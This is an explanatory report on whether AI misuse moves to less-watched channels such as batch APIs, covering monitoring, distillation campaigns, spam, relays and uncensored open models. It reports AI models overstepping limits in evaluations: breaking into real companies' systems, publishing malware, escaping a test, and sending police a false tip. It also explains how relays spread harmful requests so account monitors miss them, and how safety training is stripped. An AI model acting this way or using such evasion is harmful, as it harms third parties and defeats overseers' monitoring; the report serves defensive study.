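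The researchers then had six people attack the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers kept reusing variants of the same prompt across new sessions and accounts. This is encouraging for batch monitoring, where an abuser who submits many variants at once leaves them all in one file.

The drop in detection at higher volumes is less encouraging. A batch of 100,000 requests with seven related harmful ones would contain about 14,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, a far higher ratio than any in this experiment.

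Batches allow a more thorough search than live traffic. Brown and colleagues rejected regrouping all past conversations whenever a new one arrives, as too slow and expensive for live traffic. Anthropic's Clio avoids that problem by grouping conversations periodically, offline. A provider that has a whole batch needs to group its requests only once. Comparing every pair of embeddings in a file of 100,000 requests would take about 10 trillion operations if each embedding had 1,024 numbers, which a modern data-centre GPU can do in seconds. A language model would then have to read only the groups that looked suspicious.

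Grouping accounts can also produce false alarms. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested whether a provider can spot accounts that are working together to copy a model. Detection largely collapsed when the 50 colluding accounts were in a pool of 10,000 (0.5%) rather than 1,000 (5%). False alarms occurred at about twice the intended rate, and the paper warns providers to expect some from model evaluations, a common kind of batch job.

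### A test of live and batch refusals

None of these experiments compares a provider's live channel with its batch channel, and no published study appears to have sent the same requests through both and compared the refusals. The closest work, *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), uses "batch" in another sense. It studies what happens when a GPU processes several requests at once, which providers also do with live traffic. Grouping requests can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers, and the resulting tiny rounding differences sometimes change a refusal to compliance or the reverse.

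In tests on three small open models, automated scoring suggested that grouping changed 0.51% of the safety results. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed answers and judged only 17 to be real changes, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. Anyone comparing live and batch refusals should therefore expect a little random variation even if the provider applies identical filters, and should have people check a sample of the automated scores.

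A fair test would randomly assign each prompt in a large set to the live or the batch channel. Both groups would use the same dated version of the model, the same instructions and the same output limit. The live requests should go out while the batch is running, in case the provider changes its filters between runs. Account history could also affect the results, so the tester should use new accounts with the same approvals and rotate them between channels.

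The outcome measure needs to separate blocks by the provider's classifiers from refusals written by the model. Combining them could hide a difference in the classifiers, which are the part most likely to vary by channel. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separated the two using the stop reasons and error codes that providers return. On a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, classifiers blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%.

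Suppose the true block rates were 17.4% live and 15.4% in a batch. To have an 80% chance of detecting this two-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, each channel needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

requests, where p₁ and p₂ are the two block rates. This gives about 5,400 per channel. The number depends on how often the filters block the chosen prompts:

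| Live block rate | Batch block rate | Requests needed per channel |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 1,500 |
| 17.4% | 15.4% | 5,400 |
| 50% | 48% | 9,800 |

Sending every prompt through both channels, in random order, would require fewer prompts. If 6% of the prompts were blocked only by the live channel and 4% only by the batch channel, about 2,000 prompts would be enough. However, a provider might react to seeing the same prompt twice.

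The random-assignment version would cost about $100 on Claude Opus 5.5 for 10,800 requests of the size priced earlier, which an outside researcher could afford. Using harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would keep the test within the provider's rules, and a lower block rate in batches would suggest a looser filter there. Measuring how many harmful requests get through each channel would require real harmful prompts, and the researcher would need the provider's permission to send them because the account might otherwise be suspended partway through the test.

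## Documented abuse by automated pipelines

Published cases of abuse show what kinds of bulk work abusers have given to models, though they can't replace a controlled comparison of live and batch requests. In an automated pipeline, software sends each request and no person writes the individual prompts. Two detailed accounts of such abuse are SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot*, about a spam tool, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), about three campaigns to copy Claude. Neither mentions a batch endpoint. AkiraBot used OpenAI's live chat API. The copying campaigns used Anthropic's API and cloud platforms, which could have involved batch jobs, live requests or both.

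### Spam and influence operations

AkiraBot is a set of scripts that advertised a dubious search-engine marketing service through the contact forms and chat boxes of small businesses' websites. For each site, the software copied text from the page into a standard prompt and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write a sales message. It then got past the site's CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, and submitted the message. Because the model worded every message differently, spam filters that look for repeated text had little to detect.

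SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, analyzed archives of the tool's code and logs. The oldest files date from September 2024, and the tool was still active when the researchers published their findings in April 2025. The logs cover more than 420,000 targeted websites. Based on the January 2025 logs, SentinelLABS counts at least 80,000 of these as successfully spammed. Those logs also list about 11,000 failures.

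Every version of the tool used one of two OpenAI API keys. If the tool made one request per site over about seven months, it averaged roughly 2,000 requests a day, which would be unremarkable for a marketing company. The prompts told the model that it was a helpful assistant that writes marketing messages, and a single answer was just an advertisement, so a filter that examined one exchange at a time would have found nothing to block. A reviewer who compared the requests would have seen the template at once, but would still have needed some sign that the sender was forcing the messages through other people's contact forms, which happened outside OpenAI's systems.

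After SentinelLABS shared its research, OpenAI said it had disabled "the API key involved" and would disable any associated assets. OpenAI did not say in its statement whether its own monitoring had already noticed the account, so the case is only weak evidence that the monitoring failed.

AkiraBot could easily have waited a day for its messages, because a small business's website usually changes little in that time. The CAPTCHA had to be solved on the spot, but the language model wasn't involved in that step. All 420,000 requests would have fitted into nine of OpenAI's batch files. The operator used the live API anyway, and batching would probably have saved little. At the prices given earlier for Claude Haiku 5.5, a current small model, 420,000 short requests would cost about $126 live and $63 in batches. A spammer who already pays for proxies and CAPTCHA services has little reason to rebuild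 a working tool to save $63 over seven months.

The influence operations in OpenAI's recent reports look quite different. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One cluster produced social media comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, describes a Russian operation and an Iranian one that also used ChatGPT accounts.

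The news site Bot Mutiny summarised the October cases in *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign content. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines, and OpenAI also describes mass commenting.

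Articles and reports to a boss can wait overnight for a batch, but a comment on a post that is popular this afternoon probably can't. The batch discount is irrelevant at such small quantities, though. Even if each of the 100 articles took ten requests of the size priced earlier, the whole set would cost about $12 live on Claude Opus 5.5 and $6 in a batch. An operator who wants to read a draft and ask for changes also has a good reason to stay in the chat window.

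Volume is a poor guide to how serious such an operation is. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. Its operators used the models mostly for paperwork, so a provider that looked only for huge jobs would have missed it.

### Mass querying to copy a model

Distillation campaigns are the largest documented abusive pipelines. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models.

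| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought | What linked the traffic to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
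| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the developers bought access through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

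The 16 million exchanges averaged about 670 per account across 24,000 accounts, fewer than many honest businesses send in a day. The real distribution was surely uneven, but with an average this low, a limit on each account's volume would achieve little. A filter on individual prompts would also achieve little. Anthropic gives an example, close to prompts it saw, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Thousands of real analysts might write the same thing. Anthropic recognised the pattern when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill.

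DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. Moonshot's accounts were harder to link because they were of several types and reached the model by different routes. That difficulty is a good reason to compare records across access channels.

Anthropic has a stake in how readers interpret these cases, because it competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for American controls on chip exports. But it bases its attributions on several kinds of technical evidence, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

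#### Whether distillation can wait a day

Some of this work suits batch processing very well. A developer that wants a million worked answers to fixed questions can write all the questions in advance and loses almost nothing by waiting a day for the answers. At the Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, batching would also cut the cost of 16 million short exchanges from about $192,000 to $96,000. The actual cost would differ because the campaigns used earlier models and exchanges about coding tend to be long.

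Grading is less suited to batch processing. DeepSeek used Claude to score answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and is updated before trying again. If each batch of scores took an hour, 1,000 rounds of training would include about six weeks of waiting. Tasks that use tools have a similar problem when the tools run on the customer's machines, because Claude needs the result of one step before it can choose the next. MiniMax's campaign, about four-fifths of the total, concentrated on this kind of work. A developer willing to wait could offset some of the delay by running many tasks in parallel, so the work is awkward to do in batch but not impossible.

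Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic was watching when it released a new model of its own during the campaign, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

If the thirteen million exchanges had been sent as batch jobs, they would have filled 130 batches of the maximum size. The repeated prompts would have been easier to find, but Anthropic would have had far fewer submission times and sender addresses for spotting accounts acting in coordination. Payment records and account metadata would have been just as useful.

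The campaigns have grown since February. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That peak equals about 30 full batches a day, or an average of at most about 860 requests per account. Spreading requests across so many accounts makes sense only if the operators expect the provider to notice large totals. They would then also have reason to avoid very large batches, even at a discount, but not small ones.

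Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data these campaigns harvest by around 90% to 99%. At the Alibaba-linked peak, a 90% cut would leave 300,000 exchanges a day and a 99% cut would leave 30,000. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it recognises, so the measured amount would also fall if campaigns got better at hiding. Even so, such a large drop is moderate evidence that a provider can suppress bulk misuse without being able to recognise any single request as harmful.

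### Stolen and surveillance data

Sorting a large collection of private text is probably the abuse best suited to batch processing, but it has the least public evidence. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These included surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents, and commercial spyware vendors were among those responsible for the report's cases. Anthropic's overview of the cases doesn't give the amount of text involved or the API feature used to process it.

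Suppose a security service has copied 200,000 social media posts and wants a model to label each author's political views. The model can judge each post separately, and the resulting list of names would be just as useful the next morning. This job has the same form as the large classification tasks for which OpenAI recommends batch processing. A thief with a company's stolen emails could similarly wait overnight for results, because the copied archive wouldn't change in the meantime.

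The prompts alone may not reveal either abuse. A polling company also labels posts by political opinion, and a law firm preparing for a trial also searches thousands of emails for payments and admissions. The abusive jobs differ in who owns the data and what happens to the people in it. A request to rank named individuals for arrest would be easy to recognize, but an operator can ask for neutral labels and do the ranking later in a spreadsheet. A provider mostly has to know who its customer is to distinguish the security service from the polling company.

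Some surveillance needs prompt results. According to *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026), an Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target American naval forces. If that meant tracking ships from hour to hour, results that arrived a day late would be nearly useless, but background research on a fleet could run overnight.

### How cases reach a threat report

An abuse campaign becomes public only if somebody detects it and decides to disclose it, so the number of published cases depends on detection and disclosure as well as on the amount of abuse. Anthropic acknowledges part of this selection effect, saying that its September report covers the most notable and novel cases it found, which "aren't typical misuse."

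The report devotes 40 pages to influence operations, 37 to cyber operations, 30 to surveillance and four to scams and fraud. It selects cases for being notable or novel, so these page counts don't measure how often Claude is misused for each purpose. Anthropic could catch hundreds of routine jobs that each generate 50,000 fake reviews and have no reason to write up any of them. Because batch processing is designed for this kind of repetitive work, the report may leave out much of its misuse.

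Providers also seldom identify the endpoint an abuser used. "ChatGPT accounts" and "our API" are typical descriptions. They may omit the detail to avoid advising other abusers, or because readers of a report on Russian propaganda don't care which format the requests took. A hypothetical example shows how much batch misuse could stay out of sight. Suppose abusers ran 100 campaigns through batch APIs, providers caught 20% of them, published one in ten of those they caught, and named the endpoint in one in five of the cases they published. The chance that a given campaign would appear in print as a batch case is

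0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.004

and the chance that none of the 100 would appear is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%. A reader who began by thinking it equally likely that there were 100 such campaigns or none should, on finding no published case, still give the 100 campaigns a probability of about 40%.

If providers caught 60% of batch campaigns instead of 20%, the chance of finding no published case would drop to about 30%, and the reader's estimate would drop to about 23%. The absence of published batch cases is therefore more reassuring if providers monitor batches well, but it is uncertain whether they do.

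AkiraBot is an exception because SentinelLABS researchers read its code and could see which API it called. Their description mentions no batch call, which is fairly good evidence that AkiraBot did not use one. This is a single case, from a time when OpenAI had been offering batch processing for about a year, and it came to light because outsiders obtained files that a more careful spammer might not have left behind.

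Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the September report involved Claude Fable or the Mythos-class models, for which Anthropic requires 30 days of retention. This does not prove that compulsory logging deters abuse, because the rule took effect on 9 June and so covered less than three of the nine months in the report. Those models also have stronger safeguards, and abusers may have found cheaper models good enough. If logging on its own made abuse easier to detect, it might have led to more published cases.

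### Unattended runs with no malicious user

Anthropic's searches of its own test runs avoid part of this problem, because the company knew how many records it was searching. But they concern a different kind of harm, in which nobody was trying to misuse the model. It did something harmful while working unattended, and no one noticed for weeks or months.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic started to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and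 the firm that built the tests.

In six of the runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. In four of these, it targeted a company that happened to share its name with the fictional one, and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers during the hour or so it was available. In the sixth, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

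Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, as low as the rates at which most flags were wrong in the earlier base-rate examples. This low rate helps explain how the incidents went unnoticed, but Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting to look.

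The first search was also incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant records missed a set of other runs with internet access, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came across these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The runs contained a fourth incident, from January.

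Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work at a minute each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is good evidence that a provider can search a huge archive of finished work for one well-defined problem. It is weaker evidence that a provider can find customers' misuse this way, because a dishonest purpose is much harder to search for than a web address.

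#### The false police tip

A different kind of test led to a false police report. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, or worked around limits on its access to data. Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and their practical effect minimal.

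In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a form for sending tips to the police. Claude submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

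Claude sent a false tip to police on 18 July. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. That was 81 days after Claude sent it, longer than the "two-month delay" that the police called unacceptable. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it.

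| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in during a test of an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Collecting transcripts for METR |
| Break-ins during tests of three later models | April 2026 onwards | 24 July 2026 | A review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | A record in the test logs |

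In all of these cases Anthropic had the records it needed but was slow to examine them. Slower review, one of the four meanings of "monitored less", fits every case. Fewer filters also contributed to the break-ins, because Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do and had run those tests without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released models. Anthropic believes the usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The incidents are therefore good evidence that unattended work can go unread for months even at a company that specialises in safety, but they show little about how Anthropic screens a customer's batch.

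Holding the results for review would not have prevented any of this, because the harm came from actions Claude took during the runs. Anthropic has since deployed a classifier that checks such actions as they happen. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier looks for a model that is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before execution, ends the task and alerts a person.

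That classifier might not have caught the police tip. The model was meant to have internet access, and the message would have been proper from a real witness. Detecting the problem would have required knowing that the sender was a machine with nothing to report and that the form went to a real police department. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

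## Whether misuse moves to less watched channels

If a provider guarded live requests more closely than batches, abusers might switch to batches. Criminologists call this displacement, where a measure prevents crime in one place but some offenders carry on elsewhere. A burglar shut out of one street may try the next, return at another hour, choose a different kind of house, find another way in, or take up shoplifting instead. A new offender may also replace one the police have arrested. An abuser who moved a job from a live API to the same provider's batch API would be changing method, while one who opened an account with another company would be changing location.

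The opposite effect is diffusion of benefits, in which protection spreads to unguarded targets. It can happen because offenders overestimate how far a measure reaches, or because the alternatives aren't worth the effort. For example, when a provider closes an account over its live requests, the customer also loses access to the batch API. Someone who has encountered a classifier in live use may also assume that it checks batches.

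### Evidence from street crime and online crime

Displacement is less common than people tend to assume. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier, such as better locks. In the evaluations' 574 separate checks for side effects, displacement appeared in 26% and diffusion of benefits in 27%. Where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime.

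The percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. This doesn't establish that the measure caused the change, since burglary can rise in the next street for other reasons.

The review is also weakest on changes of method, the kind of displacement closest to switching from live requests to batches and so the most relevant here. Guerette and Bowers found 49 checks for it, but considered most of the studies too poorly designed to give a reliable rate. Researchers mainly looked for crime moving to nearby places, and found signs of it in 23% of those checks. They looked for movement to other times in only 5% of the 574 checks, but found it in 36% of those.

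A later review of policing, *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), reached a similar conclusion. It covered 65 studies in which police concentrated on small high-crime areas. Noteworthy crime reductions appeared in 62 of 78 tests, and nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. However, the review mentions one recent study that found modest displacement.

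These results may not carry over to software. A burglar has to travel to an unfamiliar area and learn which houses are empty, but a programmer can switch to a batch API by rewriting a short script. Online offenders can also prepare a replacement in advance. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examined an FBI operation against 15 "booters", services that flood a website with traffic for a fee. Three days after the seizure, one booter's new address was among the world's million most visited sites. Somebody had registered it six months before the operation and left it unused.

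Even so, a service that reopens may not recover all its customers. Researchers have to follow the users to measure this. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) followed users after a later series of booter seizures, using visits to the warning pages that police put on the seized addresses. AI providers could do something similar with their account records, but none appears to have published such a study.

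Suppose a provider tightens its live checks and harmful live requests fall from 1,000 a week to 400, while harmful batch requests rise from 50 to 110. If nothing else changed, the 60 extra batch requests moved from the live channel, so displacement was 10% of the 600-request fall and the net reduction was 540 a week. To rule out other causes, the provider would need a comparison group, such as customers who hadn't yet received the tighter checks. It would also need equally good detection on both channels, because misuse that moved to a poorly monitored batch channel would otherwise appear to have stopped.

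### When an abuser would choose batch

Criminologists often treat offenders as people who weigh rewards against risk and effort, if only roughly. On that view, an abuser compares the expected payoff of each route:

payoff = s × V − c − d

Here V is the value of the complete set of answers, s is the share the abuser expects to receive before losing access, c is the money and effort spent, and d is the loss caused by delay. The abuser moves to batch only if it has a higher payoff than every other option, including giving up.

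Suppose a fraud ring values 100,000 fake reviews at $1,000. Generating them with Claude Haiku 5.5 costs about $30 live and $15 in a batch. If the ring expects to receive half the reviews either way, its expected payoff is $470 live and $485 in a batch, so the discount barely matters. If it believes batches get less scrutiny and expects to receive 70% of the reviews, the batch payoff rises to $685. If the ring could instead spend $100 running an open model on its own computer to produce slightly worse reviews worth $900, its payoff would be $800. A batch would beat that only if the ring expected to receive more than 81.5% of the reviews.

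The first of four conditions is that the abuser must believe there is a gap, because s depends on the abuser's beliefs and not on how the provider actually monitors. Public documentation gives little reason to think so, since Anthropic explains how to find classifier refusals in batch results. An abuser could test for a gap by sending similar prompts through both channels, but that would leave a trail of refusals on the account.

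The task also has to tolerate delay. Writing fake reviews and sorting stolen emails can wait, but a hacking tool that needs the model's next instruction after every command cannot. If each batch took an hour, a 200-step attack would take more than eight days.

The account has to stay open until the job ends. If the provider closes it even a minute before a batch finishes, the abuser may get no output. Finally, there must be no easier route. This is probably the hardest condition to meet, because several other routes are cheaper, are more anonymous or don't involve a provider.

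### Free access and resale

The best measurements of how people move between channels of AI access concern those who want inference without paying for it. For *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for software that turns free chat products into unofficial APIs. They found 513 projects and traced 1,588 inference paths, each a route from a project's own API to one of 64 AI services.

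Most of these projects imitate the service's own app. One, Aurora, accepts a request in OpenAI's developer format, sends it to ChatGPT's website as a message from an anonymous visitor, and returns the answer in the format the calling program expects. The user needs no account or payment card. About 83% of the paths send requests directly in this way, and most of the rest control a web browser.

Free allowances are small, so 304 of the paths (19.1%) can choose or rotate among several accounts. For example, fifty free accounts with 20 answers a day each would provide 1,000 a day. Hou and colleagues cite an analysis in which the payments company Stripe suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies.

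Terms of service have not prevented these practices. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one, such as automated access, account sharing or redistribution.

Most of the projects (93%) date from 2026, and the number created each month rose from 41 in July to 91 in September. This is good evidence of growing interest, but it overstates growth in use. The median project had one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and ten projects had 89% of all the stars. Among the projects that the researchers could follow for three months after the month they were created, more than half received no further changes in that time.

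The study is weak evidence of displacement because it excludes developer APIs, and therefore batch endpoints, and doesn't record what users were doing before. It shows people looking for cheap inference rather than trying to escape a monitor. They are moving towards chat products, where the provider can see how a user reacts to each answer. A relay may hide some of that, since half of the paths rebuild the prompt or the conversation history before sending it.

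Buyers of resold access have similar motives. Willison (2026) describes a market, mostly in China, where resellers offer large discounts that they fund through free trials, unprotected customer-support bots, stolen cards and disputed payments. The buyers want cheap tokens or a way around geographic restrictions. Some are collecting data for distillation, and only they have an obvious reason to fear monitoring.

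#### What a reseller delivers

A buyer who uses a reseller gives up control over what happens to the request. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that resold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They sent each relay factual questions that the real model usually answers correctly and cheaper models often get wrong, then compared the answers with those from the official API. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, chance could explain the difference between the two groups (p = 0.07).

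A different answer doesn't prove that the relay substituted a cheaper model, because changed instructions or settings can also affect accuracy. When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a warning flag.

Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The researchers could check the account balance at one of them, and it had charged for the extra tokens. A relay with a low price per token can therefore be more expensive than it looks.

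These drawbacks matter to abusers. A relay can read every prompt, and Wu and colleagues could not tell whether it kept copies. A weaker model may still suit a fraudster, but not a developer who is paying for Claude's answers to use as training data. The sample probably understates the problems among shadier relays, because it included only relays that had an English interface, took cards or PayPal, and accepted small deposits.

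### Stolen keys and exposed servers

Thieves also take access that somebody else is paying for. Microsoft announced in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025) that it was naming the main developers of tools for bypassing the safeguards of AI services, including its own Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139. The company had sued in Virginia in December 2024, and its amended complaint named four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Information Security Buzz.

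The Storm-2139 network had three tiers. Creators built the tools, providers supplied them to customers, and users generated the forbidden content, including intimate images of people who had not consented. *Storm-2139*, an entry in the cyber threat database Malpedia, describes how the group used API keys stolen from companies' Azure accounts and sent requests through a reverse proxy, a server between the users and Microsoft. The users made the images with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

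The network resold stolen access for live use. Someone making an image usually wants to look at it, change the description and try again. The accounts of the case mention no batch jobs, but they are too brief to rule them out.

A thief with a stolen key can submit a huge batch job at once and may have the results within an hour, before the owner notices. But the owner may see an unfamiliar job in the account, and its files may stay there as evidence. On AWS, batch jobs need their own permission and a service role, so a stolen key that works for live calls may not work for batches.

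Some attackers avoid the large providers by finding AI servers that their owners have left open to the internet. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes three operators caught using decoy servers between March and May 2026. Two connected automated hacking tools, and the third ran a coding agent with instructions meant to suppress refusals. All three cases involved agents, which work in steps and need quick answers. Three operators are too few to show how common this is, but the cases do show that some attackers will use whatever model they can reach without paying or identifying themselves.

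### How an intermediary hides the end user

A relay usually gives each user a separate key. When a request arrives, the relay checks the key, picks one of its accounts with the AI provider, and forwards the prompt under that account. The provider sees the relay's account, payment details and internet address. Unless the relay adds a label for the user, the provider cannot tell from these details whether two prompts came from the same person.

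This weakens any monitor that counts suspicious requests by account. The classifier from the earlier examples catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If an abuser sends 10,000 requests from one account and 200 of them are harmful, the account gets about 288 flags, compared with 100 for a harmless account of that size. If a relay spreads the same 200 harmful requests evenly over 20 accounts with 10,000 requests each, every account gets about 109 flags. Each account's total varies by about 10 by chance, so none of them stands out.

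This arithmetic is the same whether the relay sends those requests live or in batches. A batch gives the provider many of the relay's requests at once, which makes similar prompts easier to group but doesn't show which end users sent them. Honest end-user labels would solve the problem on both channels, but they are optional, and a criminal running a relay has no reason to send them.

#### A lawful intermediary

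Legitimate companies also sell access to other developers' models. DigitalOcean, a cloud hosting company, offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside models it hosts itself. DigitalOcean's *Batch Inference* describes a service that accepts thousands or millions of requests in one job, runs them on spare capacity, and returns the results within 24 hours at a discount.

For OpenAI and Anthropic models, DigitalOcean passes batches through and does not keep the inputs or outputs. Those companies' own storage rules apply, so they can keep the files after the job ends, as they can for direct customers. DigitalOcean's terms, last checked on 10 November 2026, also list a retention period of 29 to 30 days for result files and up to one year for content that violates its policies. The terms don't specify which models those periods cover. The one-year rule implies that somebody checks at least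 some batch content, because a company has to identify violating content before it can apply a separate retention period to it.

DigitalOcean offers OpenAI models under zero data retention. A start-up would need OpenAI's approval for zero retention as a direct customer, but appears to get it automatically through DigitalOcean. OpenAI's classifiers may still check each request, but an investigator at OpenAI would have less text to read afterwards and might not know which DigitalOcean customer sent the request. DigitalOcean's privacy terms don't mention giving OpenAI an identifier for each customer.

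DigitalOcean presumably knows who its customers are and can close their accounts, while OpenAI or Anthropic has the classifier results and whatever text remains. The two companies would have to cooperate to connect a suspicious prompt with a person.

Anthropic's mandatory retention still applies when customers use Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 through DigitalOcean. They must accept 30 days of storage for safety reviews, and DigitalOcean automatically sends their requests to an Anthropic workspace that meets this requirement. Going through DigitalOcean therefore doesn't shorten how long an abuser's use of those models stays on record.

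### Open-weight models run offline

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no provider can filter prompts, keep a log or close an account, whether the inference is batch or live. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that developers can't trace a particular case of misuse back to its source.

The model may still refuse, but users can remove the safety training that makes it do so. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that people had deliberately stripped of safety training. One common method finds and suppresses the pattern in a model's internal numbers that accompanies a refusal. This used to require some knowledge of how the models work, but since November 2025 a tool called Heretic has made it possible with a single command. Over the same period,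 the number of new uncensored models released each month has risen from about 89 to about 338.

Other users then compress these models so that they run on ordinary computers. 10a Labs found 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 for each original, so deleting an original doesn't remove the copies. It also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend such models, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. About 16% of the applications were pipelines for processing documents, which is typical batch work and not necessarily abusive.

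New applications became much more common from mid-2025, when Ollama, a program for running models locally, was making uncensored models easy to install. Heretic had not yet multiplied the supply of these models, so ease of use seems to have mattered more than the number available. Ease of use would probably also affect whether abusers choose batch or other routes.

#### How far behind open models are

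Open models are less capable than the best closed ones, and the size of the gap depends on the test.

| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index. Its October estimate, listed in *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version of GLM on short hacking tasks and simulated attacks against whole networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, leading open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks for most of 2025.

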